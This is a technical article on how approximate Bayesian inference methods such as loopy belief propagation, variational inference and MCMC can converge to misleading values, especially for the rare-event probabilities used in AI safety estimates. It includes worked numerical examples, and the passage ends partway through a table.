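# How converged approximate inference can give false confidence in safety estimates

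## Posterior probabilities, approximation and convergence

Bayesian inference calculates how probable each of several possibilities is, given the data. It starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it according to how well that possibility predicts the data. People who assess the safety of AI systems use it to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, or how far to trust a learned model of human preferences. For most models of practical size, the exact calculation takes too much computation, so software approximates it. The software typically works in repeated steps and stops when its output no longer changes much. The output has then *converged*, or appears to have. This is only weak evidence that the answer is right, though users often rely on it, and the evidence is weakest for the very small probabilities that matter most in safety work.

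### A worked example

Suppose a company tests an AI model for a dangerous defect, using an automated monitor that may itself be broken. Before the test, the company assigns a 10% probability to a defect and a 20% probability to a broken monitor, and treats the two as independent. This is its *prior*. The monitor then raises an alarm. The *likelihood* is the probability of that alarm under each combination of the two unknowns. In this example, it is 5% for a sound model and a working monitor, 80% for a defective model and a working monitor, and 50% for a broken monitor, whether or not the model is defective.

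| Model | Monitor | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | working | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| defective | working | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
| sound | broken | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| defective | broken | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

The products in the fifth column add up to 0.2, the *normalising constant*, which is the overall probability of an alarm before anyone ran the test. Dividing each product by this constant gives the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the data. The company probably wants to know about the defect, not the monitor, so it adds the posterior probabilities in the two rows with a defective model, which gives 0.32 + 0.05 = 0.37. Summing out all the other variables in this way gives the *marginal* distribution of the defect. The alarm raises the probability of a defect from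 10% to 37%.

For unknowns $x$ and data $y$, the posterior is $p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)/Z$, where the normalising constant $Z$ is the sum of $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ over every possible $x$.

### Why exact sums become infeasible

With two unknowns the table has four rows. With $n$ two-valued unknowns it has $2^n$ rows, which is about a billion for 30 unknowns and about $10^{30}$ for 100. A computer that adds up a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years for the 100-unknown table.

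The sum can often be computed without adding the rows one by one. If many of the unknowns affect each other only through a few others, the sum breaks into small pieces. The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* describes exact algorithms that exploit this and work well on networks with few interconnections. The relevant measure is treewidth, roughly how far a graph of the variables is from being a tree. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) proves, assuming certain hypotheses from graph theory and complexity theory, that exact inference is intractable in any class of graphs whose treewidth has no upper limit. Under similar assumptions, even approximating the normalising constant to within an additive constant is intractable.

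Much of the older theory concerns Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parent variables. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) gives a short account of it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, where "fast" means that running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact inference is NP-hard because it can be used to solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula can be turned into a network in which each variable is a fair coin flip and a final node is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that this node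 is true equals the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables, so computing it would show whether the formula has a solution, and how many.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard in general, whether to within any fixed absolute error below 0.5 or to within a constant factor. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, but an algorithm that guaranteed a smaller error could solve the formula one variable at a time. It would first estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the final node is true. If the formula has a solution and the estimate is above 0.5, the exact probability cannot be zero, so some solution has that variable true. Otherwise the exact probability cannot be one, so some solution has it false. The algorithm would fix the variable to that value and repeat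 with the next, finding a solution after $n$ estimates if one exists. Random sampling cannot guarantee this accuracy in polynomial time either, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

These results have limits that matter in practice. Absolute approximation is hard because of conditioning on evidence. Without evidence, one can simulate the network forwards and count outcomes, and 10,000 runs give any probability to within about one percentage point most of the time. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, noted that a single observed variable is enough to make approximation hard in networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. Huggins explains that the condition is a bound on the ratio between the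 largest and smallest probability that a variable's value can have as its parents change. A probability that is always small is therefore harmless. The problem is near-determinism, such as a component that almost never fails in one state and usually fails in another, which is not rare in models of engineered systems.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and no one has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast methods. That is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that they lack fast methods at 96%. He had raised it from 95% after Anthropic and OpenAI proved that one well-known sum, the permanent of a matrix, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026)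 that even if these problems are hard in the worst case, solvers and neural networks could still do fine on the problems people actually have.

Researchers can no longer assume, as most did until recently, that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts the solutions of a standard kind of formula in less than exponential time. This does not yet help anyone compute a posterior. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI beats exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could hold in memory.

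### No cheap universal check

If approximation is hard, checking an approximation is hard too, at least for a check that works on every model. If a fast test accepted any estimate within 0.05 of the exact probability and rejected all others, one could run it on 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. At least one of these ten numbers would pass, and it would be the approximation that Dagum and Luby proved hard to find.

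There is a more direct result for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples by a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) shows that, under standard assumptions, it is computationally hard for any diagnostic to tell whether a chain is close to its long-run distribution by a time $t$ or still far from it at some multiple of $t$. This holds even when the diagnostic is given the chain's rule, its starting point and a correct upper bound on how long the chain needs to converge, and when any answer is accepted in borderline cases. The task is harder still when the diagnostic has to cover every starting point.

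This means that a check that takes little compute and that people apply to every model must sometimes accept bad answers, reject good ones, or give no result. People can still check a particular answer on a particular model.

### Three kinds of error

Write $q_t$ for the algorithm's output after $t$ steps, $q_\infty$ for the limit it is heading for, $p$ for the exact answer under the stated model, and $p^*$ for the truth about the world. Then

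$$q_t - p^* = (q_t - q_\infty) + (q_\infty - p) + (p - p^*).$$

The first bracket is *numerical error*, which more steps reduce. The second is *approximation error*, which comes from the method itself, so more steps don't change it. The third is *model error*, which would remain even if the computation were perfect.

The company's table has an example of each of the last two. Suppose its software can only represent distributions in which the defect and the broken monitor are independent, and that it gets both marginals right, at 0.37 and 0.5. It will then report a probability of 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.185 that both faults are present, which is 3.7 times the exact posterior of 0.05. Running the software longer would not fix this. For model error, suppose the monitor's real false-alarm rate is 25%, not the 5% that the company assumed. The company's arithmetic was correct, but redoing the table with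 the real rate lowers the probability of a defect from 37% to about 22%.

A stopping rule uses the latest change in the output, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, or some summary of recent output, rather than any of the three brackets. This gives only indirect evidence about numerical error, because many small changes can add up to a large one, and no evidence about approximation error or model error. The brackets can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so an answer can be about right by coincidence, and a better algorithm can then make it worse.

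### Wrong limits and premature stops

The failures of the common algorithms fall into two groups, and the distinction matters because the remedies differ.

An algorithm reaches a *wrong limit* when it converges to a value other than the exact answer. Loopy belief propagation, which computes marginals by passing messages around a graph with cycles, can do this because the messages carry the same evidence around a cycle and the algorithm counts it more than once. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, so its result is still wrong if the posterior lies outside that family. In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) separate two questions that users of variational inference tend to merge, namely whether the optimisation has converged and whether its result is close enough to the posterior to stand in for it.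 They write, "After convergence, the optimum is still an approximation to the truth." Running the algorithm for longer does not correct this error. If anything, it makes the wrong number look more reliable, because the remaining fluctuations disappear.

In a *premature stop*, the limit is exact, but the output looks settled before it gets close. This can happen with value iteration, which probabilistic verification software uses to compute the chance of reaching a bad state. The method repeatedly updates each state's value from its successors' values. If the true chance of harm is 0.3, and the estimate rises towards it by a thousandth of the remaining gap at each step, a rule that stops when the change falls below 0.0001 will stop at about 0.2. The estimate is then a third too low, even though every step was correct.

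MCMC chains can pass standard convergence checks even when they have missed much of the target distribution. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains on a target with two equally probable, well-separated *modes*, regions of high probability with little probability between them. All four chains started in the same mode and stayed there for 20,000 steps, so they missed half of the distribution. Users commonly require the diagnostic R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, to be below 1.01. Its highest value in 30 repetitions was 1.0023. The effective sample size, which estimates how many independent draws the samples are worth, never fell below 4,858, and the typical minimum is 200. Starting every chain in one place is bad practice, and chains started in both modes would have disagreed and produced a high R-hat. But choosing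 those starting points requires knowing roughly where the modes are, which is often what users run the chains to find out.

When an estimate levels off, it may be correct, it may have converged to a wrong value, or the run may have stopped too early, and these cases can look the same to a user. But the user can know in advance what kind of guarantee a method has, and the textbook chapter sorts approximate methods on this basis. Some return an interval that certainly contains the exact probability. Others, including many sampling methods, bound the error with a stated probability. The rest, including variational inference, are best-effort methods with no error bound.

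### Tails and rare modes

Safety estimates are especially vulnerable to this problem because they tend to concern rare events. Suppose an approximation never misstates the probability of any event by more than 0.001. That is excellent for most purposes, but if the true probability of a catastrophic output is 1 in 10,000, the approximation may give anything from zero to 11 in 10,000.

A small error in the spread of an approximation can cause a large error in its tail probabilities. Suppose a quantity's true posterior is a bell curve, and the approximation has the right centre but a standard deviation 20% too small. It then gives the chance that the quantity lies more than one true standard deviation above the centre as 11% instead of 16%, a difference few people would notice. But it gives the chance of more than four standard deviations as about 3 in 10 million instead of 3 in 100,000, which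 is too low by a factor of 110. Variational inference tends to make this kind of mistake because, as Yao and colleagues explain, the measure of closeness it usually minimises penalises approximations with overly light tails too little.

Sampling can also give a stable but wrong estimate. If harm occurs with probability one in a million, 100,000 independent samples will contain no instance of it about 90% of the time, and the estimate will stay at zero throughout the run. The number of samples needed depends on the unknown probability, which makes it hard to choose beforehand. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, pointed out that in a standard sampling bound the required number is finite only if the probability is not zero, and that deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard. Real samplers also produce correlated draws. If the harmful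 cases are in a mode that the chain never enters, as in Smola's example, a longer run may only add more draws from the safe mode.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A source of probabilities is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. It is *overconfident* if it puts too much probability on a conclusion or gives a quantity too narrow a spread. For a safety estimate, the dangerous error is usually putting too much probability on "safe". Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. In the example above, a tester who ignored the monitor and gave every model a 10% chance of a defect would be calibrated but useless.

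Exact posteriors are calibrated in one sense. If we repeatedly draw the unknowns from the prior, simulate data from the model, and compute the posterior from those data, the posterior probabilities will match the frequencies of the true values over many repetitions. In the company's case, 37% of the simulated tests that end in an alarm will involve a defective model. Yao and colleagues base one of their diagnostics on this property, since an approximate posterior that lacks it must differ from the exact one. They acknowledge that the property holds on average over data sets, not for the one at hand, and that it assumes the data come from the model, so the diagnostic cannot detect model error.

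Simulation checks are also harder to apply to tails. A few hundred simulated data sets would reveal that the "90%" intervals from the bell curve that was 20% too narrow contain the truth only about 81% of the time. Directly checking its four-standard-deviation claim would take far more, because the event occurs about once in 32,000 trials.

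## Loopy belief propagation: evidence counted more than once

Judea Pearl devised belief propagation (BP) for graphs without cycles, where passing messages along the edges quickly gives the exact marginal of every variable. People also run it on graphs with cycles, where it is called loopy BP. Engineers use loopy BP to decode error-correcting codes, and *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (Bouttier, Jardri and Denève, 2024) mentions variants in Wi-Fi and 5G. Three variables are enough to show how a cycle can make loopy BP converge to wrong marginals.

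### Messages and beliefs

Suppose each variable $x_i$ has a factor $\phi_i(x_i)$ for the evidence about it, and each edge has a factor $\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ that is large for pairs of values that go together. The joint distribution is the product of all these factors, divided by the normalising constant. The message from variable $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

$$m_{i\to j}(x_j) \propto \sum_{x_i} \phi_i(x_i)\,\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\prod_{k\in N(i)\setminus j} m_{k\to i}(x_i),$$

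where $N(i)\setminus j$ means the neighbours of $i$ other than $j$. The messages usually start out uniform, and the algorithm recomputes them until they stop changing. It then estimates each marginal by a *belief*:

$$b_i(x_i) \propto \phi_i(x_i)\prod_{k\in N(i)} m_{k\to i}(x_i).$$

The beliefs are exact on a tree. Cutting the edge between $i$ and $j$ splits the tree into two pieces. The message from $i$ to $j$ is the product of the factors in $i$'s piece and on the cut edge, summed over all the variables in that piece. The messages arriving at a variable therefore cover pieces with no variables in common. The sum over all these variables equals the product of the sums over each piece, so multiplying the messages gives the marginal. The algorithm finishes once information has crossed the longest path in the tree.

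The update leaves out the message from $j$ so that $j$'s own evidence does not come straight back to it, which is enough on a tree because the evidence has no other way back. On a cycle, evidence leaves a variable along one edge and returns along another, and the update multiplies it in again as if it were new. BP is treating incoming messages as independent when they are not, much as some estimates of rare neural-network outputs treat internal activations as independent.

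### A triangle

Three variables can each be +1 or −1. A factor $\exp(J x_i x_j)$ joins every pair and favours agreement when $J$ is positive. The only evidence is a factor $\exp(0.5\,x_1)$ on the first variable.

Flipping the sign of all three variables leaves the pair factors unchanged, so without the evidence, $x_1$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With the evidence, the odds that $x_1=+1$ are $e^{0.5}$ to $e^{-0.5}$, or 2.72 to 1, so the exact probability is 73.1% for every $J$.

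For two-valued variables a single number can represent each message. In the form that Mooij and Kappen (2007), in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, use, this number is half the log-odds the message contributes, and crossing an edge multiplies its hyperbolic tangent by $\tanh J$. A message that leaves $x_1$ and goes round the triangle crosses three edges. Once the messages have settled, the returning message $u$ must satisfy

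$$\tanh u = (\tanh J)^3 \tanh(0.5+u).$$

An equal message arrives from the other direction, so the belief that $x_1=+1$ is the logistic function of $2(0.5+2u)$.

| $J$ | Exact | BP | Numerical error left after each circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 40%, with alternating sign |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 76.8% | 7% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 90.1% | 27% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 99.7% | 37% |

The evidence contributes exactly 1 to the log-odds. BP's belief has log-odds of 2.2 at $J=1$ and 5.9 at $J=2$, as if the evidence had been counted 2.2 and 5.9 times. If $x_1=-1$ stands for a harmful outcome, its exact probability is 26.9%, but BP gives 0.28% at $J=2$, which is nearly a hundred times too low.

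At $J=1$, the belief in $x_1$ is 73.1% before any message has come back, which is correct. It then rises to 86.2%, 89.1%, 89.9% and 90.1% over successive circuits, and on the seventh circuit it moves by less than 0.0001. To anyone watching, the run would look as if it were converging well because each step is smaller than the last, yet every step takes the belief further from the exact answer. The numerical error and the approximation error happened to cancel at the start, and the iterations removed only the numerical error.

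Unrolling the graph into a tree also shows the mistake. Ihler (2007), in *Accuracy Bounds for Belief Propagation*, explains that $n$ rounds of BP give a variable the same belief as exact inference on this tree, which contains every walk of length $n$ from that variable that never doubles back along the edge it has just crossed. The triangle unrolls into a chain that repeats 1, 2, 3 in both directions, with a new copy of the evidence at every third position. BP's answer is exact for that chain, which is a different model from the one the user wrote.

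### Speed of convergence and direction of error

On a graph with a single cycle, the way BP converges does reveal the error. Bolt and van der Gaag (2006), in *Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation*, adapt an earlier result by Yair Weiss to small Bayesian networks. Write $b$ for the converged belief and $r$ for the factor by which each circuit multiplies the remaining numerical error. For a two-valued variable on the cycle, their formula then amounts to

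$$p = b - \frac{r}{1+r}\,(2b-1).$$

In the triangle at $J=1$, this gives 0.901 − 0.212 × 0.803 = 0.731, the exact answer. So the useful information is in how fast the run converged, and a user who records only that it converged loses that information. But the formula fails when cycles share variables, as they do in most models of interest.

Double counting can make BP either overconfident or underconfident. Ihler describes overconfidence as the effect when all the couplings between two-valued variables favour agreement. Bolt and van der Gaag built a network of four two-valued variables with one cycle, in which the direction of the error depended on the observation. With one observation, the exact probability of a variable was 0.09 and BP gave 0.17, which is underconfident because it is closer to 0.5. With the opposite observation, the exact probability was 0.36 and BP gave 0.28, which is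 overconfident. The direction depends on the variables whose effects meet at the observed end of the cycle. These variables already influence each other, and the observation creates an extra influence between them. BP is overconfident if the two influences have the same sign and underconfident if their signs differ.

The triangle behaves the same way. At $J=-1$ the evidence returns with its sign reversed and partly cancels itself, which is why BP gives 59.9%. The sign of $r$ also determines how the belief converges. An underconfident belief oscillates around its final value, while an overconfident one approaches it steadily. On a single cycle, then, a user would probably find the run more reassuring when the belief is overconfident, which is the more dangerous error.

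An underconfident belief is not always cautious, though. If the variable in Bolt and van der Gaag's network were a harm, the move from 0.09 to 0.17 would overstate the risk, which is the safer error, but an underconfident belief about a harm with a true probability of 90% would understate the risk.

### What BP converges to

The exact posterior minimises a quantity from physics, the Gibbs free energy: the average energy of a distribution minus its entropy, where the energy of a state is minus the logarithm of the product of its factors. Computing the entropy of the full distribution is as hard as the original problem. The *Bethe free energy* keeps the average energy and replaces the entropy with

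$$S_B = \sum_{(i,j)} S_{ij} + \sum_i (1-d_i)\,S_i,$$

where $S_{ij}$ and $S_i$ are the entropies of the pair and single marginals and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$. The second sum corrects for variables that appear in several pairs. On a tree this is exactly the true entropy. On a graph with cycles it ignores all dependence beyond the pairs and, as Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011), in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities*, point out, it may even be negative, which no true entropy of discrete variables can be.

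Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss showed that the fixed points of BP, where updating the messages leaves them unchanged, are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy. Heskes (2002), in *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation*, proved that the stable fixed points are local minima. These results give a reason to use BP, since the Bethe free energy is often close to the Gibbs free energy. But convergence establishes only that the messages have found a local minimum of the Bethe free energy, which is a substitute for the Gibbs free energy.

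The minimisation runs over *pseudomarginals*, which are probabilities for single variables and pairs that are locally consistent, so that summing a pair's table over one variable gives the other variable's belief. They may not be the marginals of any joint distribution. For example, when the triangle has no evidence and $J=-1$, BP correctly gives each variable 50%, but it gives each pair an 88% chance of disagreeing. This is impossible because at most two pairs among three two-valued variables can disagree at once. The three probabilities of disagreement therefore cannot add up to more than 2, but BP's add up to 2.64. The exact probability for each pair is 66%. Checking only the single-variable beliefs would not reveal the error.

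BP can also have several fixed points when the graph has more than one cycle. For example, suppose all six pairs of four variables are coupled at $J=1$, with a small evidence factor $\exp(0.01\,x_1)$. The exact probability that $x_1=+1$ is 50.5%, but BP converges to 99.6% from uniform messages and to about 0.4% from messages that strongly favour −1. A few restarts would reveal the problem here, but in the triangle every start leads to the same wrong value, so agreement between restarts is also weak evidence of accuracy.

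*Counting the Fixed Points of Binary Belief Propagation* (Watanabe, 2026) derives the number of solutions to the fixed-point equations. For four fully connected variables, there are generally 48 solutions, counting complex ones, and most of them are not probabilities. A follow-up, *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (Watanabe, 2026), proves that the number is finite for every choice of real couplings and evidence. It also cites an earlier result that, with positive couplings of any strength, BP is guaranteed to have a single fixed point only if each connected part of the graph is a tree or has one cycle.

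Fitting a model's parameters so that BP's output matches marginals known from data cannot always correct the approximation error. Pitkow and colleagues proved that BP cannot converge to some marginals under any parameters. In their simplest example, four variables are fully connected with equal couplings $J$. The true marginals become unreachable once $J$ exceeds 0.316, at which point any two variables agree about 75% of the time. The Bethe free energy curves downwards in some direction at those marginals, so they cannot be a minimum. Learning in such cases can leave the beliefs worse than before. The same paper shows that averaging the beliefs from many runs with slightly different parameters can partially remedy this. The average can match the target marginals even when no single run comes close, but finding the right spread of parameters requires knowing those marginals.

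### Gaussian models

Weiss and Freeman proved in 2001 that if BP converges on a Gaussian model, its means are exact for any graph, but its variances are generally wrong.

Three Gaussian variables connected in a triangle show how BP can get the mean right but the variance wrong. Suppose the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix, has 1 on the diagonal and −0.4 elsewhere, and a factor $\exp(x_1)$ pulls the first variable upwards. BP gives the exact mean of $x_1$, 2.14. The exact variance is also 2.14, but BP gives 1.67. If the off-diagonal entries are −0.49, the exact variance is 17.1 and BP's is 5.0, so the reported standard deviation is 46% too small. If they are +0.4, BP's variance is too large, at 1.67 instead of 1.30.

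This pattern is awkward for safety estimates because a team that checked such a system's best guesses against known values would find them perfect, and might reasonably trust the error bars too. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (Yang, Wang and Lan, 2026) still describes the variances as a long-standing problem.

### The 1999 experiments

*Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 1999) provides the best evidence that convergence is some indication of accuracy. They compared BP's beliefs with exact marginals on four networks, all with many cycles, and counted a run as converged when no belief changed by more than 0.0001 between rounds.

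Two of the networks were synthetic. PYRAMID was a layered network of the kind used in image analysis, and toyQMR was a small random network of diseases and symptoms. ALARM was a real network for monitoring patients in intensive care. BP always converged on these three networks, after an average of about 10 rounds on PYRAMID, 9 on toyQMR and 15 on ALARM, and its beliefs were close to the exact marginals. On PYRAMID and toyQMR, the authors also compared BP with a simple sampling method at 200 samples, which took 20 times as many iterations as BP on PYRAMID.

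The fourth network, QMR-DT, was a real diagnostic model with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. The authors ran BP on the four patient cases for which exact answers existed, and it converged on none of them. Nearly all the beliefs flipped between two quite different values, and the exact posterior did not always lie between them.

They then looked for the cause. Diseases in QMR-DT have very low prior probabilities, typically around one in a thousand. When they gave toyQMR similarly low priors, it began to oscillate, and small link weights had a similar effect. When they gave QMR-DT priors drawn at random between 0 and 1, all four cases converged and the beliefs were accurate. They suspected that evidence improbable under the model might be the cause, but PYRAMID still converged when they gave it such evidence, so the explanation remained incomplete.

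They also tried to stop the oscillation. Averaging the two values gave poor results. They then used *momentum*, which replaces each new message with a weighted average of the new and previous ones. This makes a fixed point easier to reach without changing the fixed points themselves. Momentum changed nothing on the networks that already converged. On QMR-DT, a small amount of it brought three of the four cases to convergence at a looser threshold of 0.001, but several of the resulting beliefs were far from the exact values.

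Murphy and colleagues suggested that convergence might indicate whether BP suits a given problem. Their results partly support this: oscillation is a useful warning, and when BP converges unaided on a network like the first three, its answers are probably close to correct. But as the momentum runs show, a user who adds momentum, or the similar technique of damping, because the first run would not converge removes the warning without fixing the problem. Mooij and Kappen report a similar "folklore" that if one has to force BP to converge, one should expect poor results, and they add that theory does not yet account for it.

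The check is not always reliable, because on the triangle BP converges unaided from any start, but to 99.7% instead of 73.1%. The experiments are also weak evidence about accuracy for small probabilities, because they compared approximate and exact beliefs on plots scaled from 0 to 1, where 0.001 and 0.00001 look the same. The network that failed was the one with rare causes, and a rare harm would be modeled in the same way.

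Damped BP cannot reach some fixed points. Heskes gives an example with four two-valued variables and strong couplings in which plain BP cycles erratically and heavily damped BP cycles smoothly. A slower "double-loop" algorithm, which minimises the Bethe free energy directly, does converge in this example, but the result may still be poor. In tests on small random graphs by Bouttier and colleagues, a double-loop method did much worse than their own corrected version of BP.

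### Guarantees of convergence and guarantees of accuracy

Theorists have found conditions under which BP must converge, and these are easy to mistake for conditions under which it is right. For two-valued variables with pairwise couplings, Mooij and Kappen prove that BP converges to a single fixed point from any starting messages if, at every variable,

$$(\text{number of neighbours} - 1)\times \tanh|J| < 1,$$

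taking the strongest coupling at that variable. Under this condition each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of messages by at least a fixed factor, so all starts end in the same place. They also give a sharper test, based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the couplings.

In the triangle every variable has two neighbours, so the condition is $\tanh|J|<1$, which holds for every finite $J$. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence at $J=2$, where BP understates the chance of −1 by a factor of nearly 100. For four fully connected variables, the condition requires $J$ below 0.549, which correctly excludes the example with two opposite answers. Mooij and Kappen list the accuracy of a converged result as a separate open problem.

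Ihler's bounds give an interval around each belief that is certain to contain the exact marginal. His method cuts each branch of the unrolled tree where it returns to a variable it has already visited. It treats everything beyond the cut as completely unknown, then works back towards the root, calculating how much of that uncertainty each edge factor passes on. Stronger couplings pass on more. BP's belief and the exact marginal both correspond to some choice of the unknown information, so they can differ by no more than the uncertainty that reaches the root.

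For the triangle, the recursion gives an interval of 60% to 88% at $J=0.5$, where BP's belief is 76.8%. The interval is 17% to 99.8% at $J=1$ and 0.3% to practically 100% at $J=2$. All three contain the true probability, 73.1%, as guaranteed. The intervals become too wide to be useful as bounds when BP becomes badly wrong, but their width is a valuable warning. At $J=2$ the messages have settled and the convergence theorem holds, and only the interval indicates that BP's belief is almost worthless. The main practical obstacle is size, because in a densely connected graph the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of variables.

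### Corrections

Bouttier and colleagues' Circular BP tries to subtract the effect of cycles by adding adjustable parameters to the update. When plain BP computes the message to $j$, it leaves out all of the message that came from $j$. Circular BP can leave out more or less than that, and it can also scale down the total at each variable to counter amplification. Bouttier and colleagues tuned these parameters on random graphs of nine variables, using 200 examples per graph with exact marginals, and tested them on 100 new examples. Circular BP was close to the exact answers at every density of connections. Plain BP did fairly well on the sparsest graphs and very badly on some of the denser ones, where it failed to converge.

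The difficulty is that training needs exact marginals, which are unavailable on a large graph, and the tuned parameters apply only to the graph and couplings they were trained on. The paper also describes a second training rule that doesn't need exact marginals. This rule is less accurate, but the paper applies it to a graph of 784 variables to clean up images of handwritten digits.

They also prove that some choice of parameters makes Circular BP converge for any evidence on a given graph. The proof scales the messages down far enough to ensure this. In the extreme case, the algorithm converges immediately with every belief at 50%, whatever the evidence, so this guarantee also covers only convergence.

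Physicists who use BP to simulate quantum systems calculate what it leaves out. The exact normalising constant equals BP's estimate plus a series of terms, one for each cycle or combination of cycles. The triangle has only one term. At $J=1$ it adds 27% to BP's estimate, the same number as the convergence rate, and the sum is exact. Larger graphs have too many terms to add up, and the plain series often converges slowly, according to *Algorithmic Locality of Quantum Tensor Network Belief Propagation* (2026). That paper uses a rearranged version, the cluster expansion, which has provable convergence properties.

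*Belief Propagation and Tensor Network Expansions for Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2026) proves that the error from cutting off this expansion falls roughly exponentially with the size of the largest cluster kept, if the contributions of longer cycles decay fast enough. To rely on this guarantee, the user has to establish that condition for their model. In tests on a standard model of magnetism, *Beyond Belief Propagation* (2025) found exponential decay at every temperature, but the decay was slower deep in the ordered phase, where the variables strongly agree with each other, so more terms are needed there.

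Yang and colleagues enlarge the neighbourhood that each message covers, so that the algorithm handles short cycles exactly and approximates only the long ones. They prove that if the neighbourhoods are large enough to contain every cycle, the messages reach a unique fixed point in at most as many rounds as there are variables, and all the marginals are exact, including Gaussian variances. On models of electrical grids, accuracy generally improved as the neighbourhoods grew, and on several of them the method reached the exact answer. With neighbourhoods below the guaranteed size, the method may not converge. That size depends on the length of the longest cycle, which is NP-hard to compute, so on a large graph the user generally cannot tell in advance how large the neighbourhoods must be. The user can still enlarge them as far as computing resources allow and check whether the beliefs change.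 Beliefs that stay the same are better evidence of accuracy than converged messages, because each enlargement takes in cycles that the previous run only approximated.

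## Variational inference: the best fit within a restricted family

Variational inference (VI) minimises the Gibbs free energy itself, rather than a substitute as loopy BP does, but searches only a limited family of distributions, such as normal distributions or distributions in which all the unknowns are independent. This turns inference into an optimisation problem, which can often be solved in minutes when sampling would take hours. But the optimisation doesn't show how far the best member of the family is from the posterior.

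### The evidence lower bound

For every value of the unknowns $x$, $\log p(y) = \log p(x,y) - \log p(x \mid y)$. Take any distribution $q(x)$, add and subtract $\log q(x)$, and average over draws from $q$. This gives

$$\log p(y) = \underbrace{E_q[\log p(x,y) - \log q(x)]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{E_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x \mid y)]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if $q$ equals the posterior and positive otherwise, so the other term never exceeds $\log p(y)$. Statisticians also call the normalising constant $p(y)$ the evidence, which is why this term is named the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO is the Gibbs free energy with its sign reversed.

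The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the joint density $p(x,y)$, which is easy to evaluate, so VI can move $q$ towards a posterior that nobody can compute. But the user would need to know $\log p(y)$ to work out how much KL divergence remains, and if that were easy to compute, there would be little need for VI.

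The company's defect test is small enough to show the gap. VI gets both marginals wrong, although the earlier example assumed that software treating the defect and the broken monitor as independent would get them right. VI updates each probability in turn while holding the other fixed, and within about ten rounds it settles on a 29% chance of a defect and a 53% chance of a broken monitor, instead of 37% and 50%. There is only one optimum, so every restart gives the same answer. The ELBO levels off at −1.804, while $\log p(y)$ is $\ln 0.2 = -1.609$, so the KL divergence is 0.195. Someone without the exact table would see only the −1.804, which could equally come from a perfect fit to a model whose evidence is slightly lower.

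Users can rank two fits to the same posterior by their ELBOs, as long as the software dropped the same constants from both. But the ELBO's scale has no absolute meaning, and Yao and colleagues call the ELBO "next to useless" for judging how good a fit is.

### Two correlated variables

The most common restriction is the *mean-field* family, which treats all the unknowns as independent. Suppose the posterior is a normal distribution over two variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation $\rho$. Among independent normal distributions with the correct means and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$,

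$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\left[\frac{v_1+v_2}{1-\rho^2} - 2 + \ln(1-\rho^2) - \ln v_1 - \ln v_2\right].$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $v_1 = v_2 = 1-\rho^2$. This is each variable's variance when the other is known exactly, but the fit uses it as the variance when neither is known.

| Correlation | Variance of the fit (true: 1) | True coverage of its 95% interval | Reported chance of exceeding 3 (true: 1.35 × 10⁻³) | Remaining KL |
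|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 91% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 84% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.34 |
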